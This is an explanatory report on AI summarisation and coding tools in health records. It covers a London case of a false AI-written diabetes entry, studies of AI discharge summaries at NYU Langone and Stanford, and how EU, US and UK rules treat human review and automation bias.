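The only first-hand report is Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, was invited to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. When he said he wasn't diabetic, they went through his notes together and found summaries written by AI.

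He then requested his full record, which Nolan has seen. One entry was labelled as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. According to this entry, the patient had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in late 2024 and was taking several drugs, with doses listed. It also described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease. Other records that Nolan saw contradicted the diabetes diagnosis and the drugs. The patient says he had no chest pain or shortness of breath and had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis, which the entry did not mention.

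The entry gave the source of the document as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City". An NHS worker told Nolan that the leap from tonsillitis to angina was alarming. But the address looks like filler text from a sample document, so Annie may not have misread the tonsillitis letter. The model could have invented a letter because the scan was blank or unreadable, or a sample letter could have been included in its input by mistake. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so these explanations are guesses.

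### How the wrong version entered the record

Dr Matthew Noble, whom Nolan describes as a representative of the NHS, said a medical summariser at the practice had spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but then got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said the practice's use of AI was limited and supervised.

If Noble is right, this was not automation bias, because the summariser had read the draft closely enough to reject it. The failure came afterwards, when the software apparently let them save the uncorrected text. But the only public evidence for this is Noble's account. A summariser who approved the draft without reading it would have left the same entry in the record. An editing log, if the software keeps one, could show which happened.

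Noble also said that AI never processes documents, because Anima only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer. Anima (2024) describes a larger role for Annie, which reads each document, summarises it, matches it to a patient, and suggests codes and follow-up tasks. Staff can add the codes straight to the record. In both descriptions a person gives final approval, so the false entry got past the check meant to stop it. Anima also tells practices that Annie "can't miss anything", which gives staff little reason to look for mistakes.

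Staff may also have little time to check the AI's output. Anima's *A 900 Document Backlog to Same-Day Processing* (2025) describes two practices with a total of 34,000 patients that receive 150 to 200 documents a day and at times had nearly 1,000 waiting. During a three-month trial of the tool, the time per document fell from 4 minutes 24 seconds to 2 minutes 3 seconds, and it later dropped below a minute in the best month. At first, staff compared the AI's output with the original documents to build trust, and Anima says people still need to check it. Some letters need only a glance, but a minute is not long to read a complicated one and compare it with a summary and a set of codes. Nolan does not name the practice in the London case, so that practice may have worked quite differently.

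Such tools are common in English general practice. For NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), suppliers reported 197 deployments of document automation in the South East, a region of about 650 practices that does not include London. Anima accounted for 93 of them. The true number is probably higher, because the survey got answers for only 60% of the products it covered. In *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (June 2026), Chiddingfold Surgery assured patients that trained staff review and validate every code the system suggests, an assurance the London practice could also have given.

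### A correct search can return the wrong patient

Nolan presumes that the false entry led to the screening invitation, but nobody has confirmed it. It is also unclear from the article whether the diabetes diagnosis was coded or only in the text. The likely route is that staff accepted a suggested code for type 2 diabetes, which then sat in the record beside the codes that the patient's doctors had entered. The next search for people with type 2 diabetes would then return him, even if the concept set and the query had no errors.

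A false code in a patient's record can cause every later search that uses the code to include or exclude him wrongly. A wrong query affects only one search, and correcting it fixes the list for every patient. The man in London could have appeared on a list for a diabetes review or a drug trial. If the angina was coded too, a trial that excludes people with heart disease would have left him out. The accuracy test in Nottingham would have counted him as a correct result.

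Checking his chart might not have helped either. A reviewer would have found an entry with a diagnosis date, drugs and doses, and would have had good reason to keep him on the list. A source link would have led to the same entry. The evidence against the diagnosis was mostly what his record presumably lacked, such as high blood-sugar results and diabetes prescriptions from the practice.

A random sample of charts is also a poor way to find such entries. Suppose a practice has 2,000 patients with diabetes and ten more with a false diabetes code. A random sample of 50 of these 2,010 charts would contain none of the ten about 78% of the time. The practice would do better to search for patients who have a diabetes code but no blood-sugar result in the diabetic range and no diabetes prescription. This search would also return some patients who do have diabetes, such as those tested at another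 practice, so someone would have to review the matches.

Often nobody reads the chart before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England counted 121 sites in the South East that used software to identify patients due for an appointment and invite them. The patient may then be the first person able to notice an error. In the London case, the patient was young and healthy, and a nurse thought to ask. An overweight man of 60 might have believed the letter. The NHS worker who spoke to Nolan said that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was a problem.

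### Gestational diabetes and the Covid shielding list

Automated selection can also go wrong when the record is true and no LLM is involved. In February 2021, England used a risk calculator called QCovid to add 1.7 million people to its Shielded Patient List. People on this list received advice to stay at home, and those not yet vaccinated got priority for a Covid vaccine. Pulse's *History of gestational diabetes prompting patients to shield under new algorithm* reports that those added included many healthy younger women, some of whom had previously had gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that develops in pregnancy and usually disappears after the birth.

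NHS Digital, then the agency responsible for national health data, gave two possible reasons for mistakes. QCovid drew on coded data from several systems, so it may have counted some women as having diabetes when they had only had gestational diabetes. Where data were missing, it may have defaulted to a higher risk as a precaution. But in the same statement, quoted in Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021), the agency said the result would be appropriate for many of the women. Gestational diabetes raises the risk of type 2 diabetes later, and some women may have type 2 without knowing. The reports do not give the number of women who were on the list by mistake.

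The cut-off for joining the list helps explain why it included young women. According to the GPs' professional body (RCGP, 2021), people qualified if their risk of catching Covid and dying from it was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of a person of the same age and sex with no other conditions. If a healthy young woman's risk was 1 in 100,000, another woman of her age would have qualified at 1 in 10,000, which is still 50 times lower than 0.5%. Under the second rule, a false record of diabetes could put someone on the list whose actual risk was tiny.

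In the London case, a search that was probably correct picked up a false record. At least some of the women had accurate records, but the selection treated one condition as another, as a concept set that is too broad would. This kind of error is easier to notice because it affects many people at once. Reports of young women receiving unexpected letters spread within days. One woman told the BBC's *Covid* that she first thought her letter was a hoax, and that her GP could not explain why she was on the list. GPs had not needed to run the calculator or send the letters themselves.

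Correcting the list took more work than creating it. NHS Digital later allowed GPs to remove a woman who asked, if she had no other significant conditions and a body mass index between 16 and 41. Pulse reported that she also needed a blood-sugar result below the diabetic range, from a test taken since the birth and within the past year. A woman who did not question her letter would have stayed on the list.

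### NYU Langone's lightly edited summaries

General practices take codes from discharge summaries, among other documents, so an error in a hospital's AI draft could end up in a GP record too. NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, tested an AI tool that drafts the "hospital course", the part of the summary that describes what happened during the stay. The tool was part of the record system made by Epic, a large American supplier, and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023.

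Ten residents edited both the AI draft and the version written by the patient's own clinicians, in random order and without being told which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the record and 3 minutes to improve each version. The researchers measured the editing as the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the longer text.

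| Average per summary | AI draft | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Change in meaning, as estimated by software | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing the author. Two of them rated each pair, giving 200 ratings. In 129 ratings, they saw no difference in confabulations, meaning invented or wrong statements. In 52, they judged the physician-written version freer of confabulations, though only slightly so in 43 of these. In the other 19, they judged the AI version freer of them.

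These ratings cover the errors that remained after editing, which are the ones that matter to patients. Nobody counted the errors in the unedited drafts, so the share that the residents caught is unknown. If the AI drafts started with far more errors, the residents could have caught most of them and still left more behind. The raters chose exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging.

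The light editing is more likely to reflect better-written AI drafts than automation bias. The table shows that residents cut about as much from both versions but added much less to the AI drafts, which suggests that these had fewer gaps. The attending physicians also rated the edited AI versions as more complete. As with the drafted replies to patients, the amount of editing is a poor measure of vigilance in any case, because it depends on the error. Correcting a wrong dose takes one or two characters, while the London summary needed a complete rewrite.

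The extra errors are better evidence of a problem, but automation bias may not have caused them. Small and colleagues list it as one possible cause, alongside the model's training, the prompt, how the tool processed notes and the study design. The residents were not told which text came from a computer. Unless they recognised the AI's style, they could not have trusted it *because* a computer wrote it. They may have trusted it because it read well, and a fluent summary by a colleague could have had the same effect.

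Some of the errors were also hard to spot. Attending physicians attributed many of them to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The models of the time could not process the notes from a whole stay at once, so the tool summarised individual notes, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between days. A resident had to compare several notes to catch a wrong sequence. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that 10 minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to notice subtle mistakes. The time limit was the same for both versions, but it would do more harm where errors take longer to check.

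A future experiment could separate these explanations by giving residents the same text, with the same planted errors, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. NYU Langone has instead planned a randomised trial that will give the tool to only some clinicians and compare the two groups' note quality and time spent on notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The hospital has also added source links to the summaries, and newer models have made the summaries of summaries unnecessary.

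### Stanford's safety ratings and time savings

Stanford's pilot tested AI summaries in routine care on one unit with 11 physicians from August to October 2025. Every night, an LLM drafted a hospital course for each patient, and the physicians got the drafts by email. *MedAgentBrief* reports that they used the AI text, with edits, in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

Physicians who gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts reported inaccuracies in 20, besides the omissions and rare hallucinations mentioned earlier. They judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm and 11 had potential for mild harm, which they thought unlikely in nine. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the original treatment was complete and the tablets were meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers concluded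 that this posed no risk, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*.

These ratings cover only the errors that physicians noticed, so automation bias would make the tool look safer. The published paper, as quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, argues that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but this was bound to be true because the omissions came from the physicians' own feedback. An independent reader would have to check the full record for omissions the physicians missed.

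The sample was also skewed toward drafts that physicians used. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they rejected some drafts because of mistakes, the ratings would understate how often the tool made errors.

Some omissions would have occurred however carefully the tool was prompted. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains that some of the missing events happened after the overnight draft, and that some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes the tool could read. The drafts' source links could not reveal either kind of omission.

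Physicians also overestimated the time the tool saved them. They believed it saved more than 10 minutes per summary, and nearly a third thought it saved more than 15. Median time fell by up to 2.9 minutes for five of the seven physicians with earlier data, and rose by up to 1.5 minutes for the other two. The researchers think the savings seemed larger because revising a draft felt easier than writing one.

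Part of the gap could come from how time was measured. The logs recorded time spent in the discharge summary, so they probably missed any time saved searching through notes and the time spent reading the emailed draft. But if physicians can misjudge their own time by this much, their reports of how carefully they check AI text may also be unreliable.

The pilot had no control group. Among the ten physicians who completed both surveys, burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, while the change in reported mental workload was small enough to be due to chance. The tool stayed in use until April 2026, when Stanford switched it off ahead of a similar product from the supplier of its record system.

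### The UCLA trial of Epic's chart summaries

A much larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had no published results as of early October 2026. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a plan to randomise 284 outpatient physicians and other senior clinicians to Epic's chart summaries or usual care for 90 days. The trial started in February 2026 and is past its expected completion date, according to Syfrah.

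Its main outcome is how demanding clinicians say their work is. The study will also measure time spent in the record system and test whether knowledge of AI changes how people use the tool or benefit from it. The registered outcomes do not include errors in the summaries or how often clinicians check them against the record. As with Scout, a lower workload could therefore reflect less checking.

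## What European, American and British rules require of human checking

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all treat human review as a safeguard for AI in health care. Their rules focus much more on whether a person can check the output than on whether people catch its mistakes.

Suppose a tool searches a practice's records for people aged 75 or over who take at least 15 medicines and have had no medication review in the past year. A pharmacist looks through the list and decides whom to invite. The European and British rules can apply to a whole list like this, while the American test was written for advice about one patient at a time.

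### European Union: staying aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

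The maker of the medication-review tool could meet much of Article 14 by showing the search criteria, letting the pharmacist remove names, and explaining how often the tool is wrong. The article does not require the maker to measure how many wrong names pharmacists notice. A regulator might read such a duty into the word "effectively", since oversight that misses most errors is hardly effective, but the text sets no test or minimum detection rate.

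The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 contains no similar rule for medical records.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's focus on providers and awareness. Automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system, and providers have little control over that setting. The maker of the medication-review tool can warn the pharmacist about over-reliance, but it can't decide whether she has ten minutes or two hours for the list. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of just requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on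 automation bias.

Article 14 may not cover the tool, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, as adopted in 2024, a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. A system is also generally high-risk if the Act lists its use. The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for public health services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Inviting people to a medication review is probably neither of these.

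The answer then depends on whether the tool is a medical device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Two tools that give the pharmacist the same list of names could therefore be classified differently. A tool that only finds patients who match the pharmacist's own criteria probably isn't a medical device, but one that itself assesses which patients are at risk from their medicines probably is. EU device rules usually require an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions.

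Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the article's wording but postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published advice on how to comply in its *Human oversight guideline*.

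### United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law approaches the matter from the other side. If a professional can check the software's reasoning, the software may escape regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which is binding, sets four conditions for this exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
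2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses and test results.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is advice, and a company can meet the fourth condition in ways it doesn't describe. FDA (2026) describes automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of both commission and omission. It adds that the bias gets worse in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information.

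Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, even if it explains its recommendations well. The 2022 version of the guidance treated urgency under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the move makes little practical difference and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A routine medication review should not count as time-critical.

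For software used for decisions that are not urgent, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the data the software uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about each patient and flag missing data. The medication-review tool, for example, could show each person's medicines and the date of their last review, with a warning if the record has no date.

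The FDA applies the test to an example tool that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its users have enough time to check its suggestions. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because users can't see which information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors led to the suggestion. This decision doesn't depend on how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion.

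The FDA says that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. Such a test could include planted errors, but the FDA doesn't ask for them in its guidance. Software that meets all four conditions is not a device, so the FDA will not normally examine whether professionals do the review on which its exemption is based.

The FDA's January revision was part of an effort to regulate less. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and note that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment.

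### Does the American test cover a patient list?

The FDA's examples of exempt software include reminders that a patient with diabetes is due for a blood-sugar test, based on the diagnosis and the date of the last test. A list of people due for a medication review does much the same for many patients at once. If the list goes to a pharmacist and shows why each person is on it, the tool that produces it could well be exempt too.

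The exemption fits less well if the list goes to a practice manager. The FDA defines health care professionals as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, so many managers and receptionists would not qualify. However, the same law also exempts software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including population health management. That exemption may cover a list that a manager uses to book appointments. A search that only counts patients for an audit recommends no treatment and may not be a device at all.

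Even where the fourth condition applies, it does little for patients the search missed. The pharmacist can review the basis for each recommendation on the list, but the software makes no recommendation about someone it left out. The FDA's advice to flag missing data would help only if the tool also listed the people it could not assess, such as those whose medicines appear only in a hospital letter.

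### United Kingdom: a hazard log and a named clinician

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software, such as a hospital or general practice. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could contribute to patient harm and what they are doing about them. Both must also appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior registered clinician. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work can include evaluating the evidence that risks have been reduced or accepted. A small practice without a suitable person may turn to its commissioner or primary care network.

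NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, which date from 2018. This usually means that they have to take a standard seriously but can depart from it for a good reason. The standards are therefore slightly less binding than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests. That page, last reviewed in January 2023, calls them legally required. Since 2018, Parliament has created a duty to comply with information standards and extended it to IT suppliers. Future versions of the two standards are likely to use these stronger powers.

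Compliance also seems patchy. Participants in 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but thought they were inadequate on AI and that compliance checks were too weak. A consultation on both standards closed in September 2026.

Other British rules depend on what the AI does. In a June 2025 letter, NHS England warned that some practices were using non-compliant ambient scribes, tools that turn a recorded consultation into notes. It required all summarising tools to be registered with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. Tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments must be Class IIa. Organisations must also complete a DCB0160 assessment and a data protection assessment before use, and they are liable if they don't comply. Wessex LMCs (2023) describe a regional NHS programme for such tools that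 similarly supports only practices that accept that they are responsible for the risk.

The rules for software that codes letters are lighter. NHS England's South East team classes it as administrative software, not a medical device, because processing a document does not itself diagnose or treat anyone. The software still needs a DCB0129 safety case, but suppliers did not consistently provide evidence of one. A tool that both summarises and codes letters, like the one in the London incident, doesn't clearly belong to either category.

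The medication-review tool also fits two categories. The South East team describes "call and recall" software as finding eligible patients and inviting them to appointments, and does not count it as a medical device. It describes "case finding" software as identifying groups of patients who need a review or proactive contact, and expects this to be Class IIa. British device rules require an outside body to assess Class IIa software, so the supplier's description of the tool may determine whether it needs that assessment. The team's table is a regional interpretation, though, and does not bind the MHRA.

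### A hazard entry for a misread abbreviation

Hazard logs can cover patient lists. Lay (2024) describes a regional log that the NHS in the South West of England wrote for Brave AI, a tool that identifies people at risk of an unplanned hospital admission. Local teams could adapt the log.

Suppose a pharmacist asks the medication-review tool for patients on PERT and it searches for pertuzumab, the mistake ClinQueryAgent made in Nottingham. An invented entry for this hazard could look like this.

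| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool lists the wrong patients for a medication review |
| Cause | It reads "PERT" as pertuzumab instead of pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy |
| Possible harm | Patients who need enzymes get no review and may run out during a shortage |
| Existing controls | The query names the drug, and a pharmacist approves the list |
| Initial clinical risk | Considerable severity, medium likelihood |
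| Further controls | The tool asks which meaning the user intends, and staff check that five patients known to take enzymes are on the list |
| Evidence | Results for 50 common abbreviations, and the share of staff who caught a planted wrong drug |
| Residual clinical risk | Considerable severity, low likelihood |
| Owner and status | Clinical safety officer; open until staff testing is complete |

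The initial risk score is the entry most likely to be wrong. NHS England's template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret these terms in many ways. If the initial score already accounts for the pharmacist's approval, it includes a guess about how often the pharmacist will notice the error.

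That guess can change the result a great deal. Suppose the tool misreads an abbreviation in 10 of every 1,000 searches. If pharmacists catch 90% of these errors, one wrong list gets through. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies, physicians caught no single error more than 35% of the time. At that rate, between six and seven wrong lists would get through. Pharmacists checking a drug name might do much better, but the practice would have to test them to find out.

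The British standards come closer than Article 14 or the FDA's test to requiring such evidence, because the safety officer has to judge whether the controls have reduced the risk. *UK Core Hazard Log*, the log for a set of NHS data specifications, refers to supporting evidence for its controls, and the officer must approve each new version. But a practice could still list "staff trained to check results" as a control and cite an attendance sheet as evidence. The officer should ask for stronger evidence than that, because trained physicians have followed wrong AI advice.

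### Should the rules rely on human review?

Legislators in the EU and the US both have reasons to rely on human checking. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. For example, a pharmacist may know that a patient had a hospital review last week, which no improvement to the search would reveal if the letter has not arrived. The FDA argues that software needs less regulation when professionals can see the basis for a recommendation, because they can then use their own judgement.

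In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, complains that many see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. He argues that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they often can't see how a model reached its result.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem may grow as the technology improves, because people trust a tool more when it is more accurate, as Romeo and Conti also describe. The essay says Article 14 doesn't seriously address this. A better tool could still lead to fewer errors overall. A pharmacist who misses half of 10 wrong names leaves 5 on the list, while one who misses a fifth of 100 leaves 20.

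The critics have the stronger case against treating review as proof of safety, but their arguments do not justify removing it. Coordinators in the oncology trial were more accurate with the AI than either was alone, and the research assistant at Dana-Farber stopped nearly a quarter of the AI's emails. A sensible rule would keep the reviewer and require the supplier or the hospital to test what the reviewer catches. For the medication-review tool, the practice could put 20 patients who don't qualify on a trial list and count how many the pharmacist removes. It would also need to check a sample of patients the tool left out, since reviewing the list cannot reveal who is missing from it.
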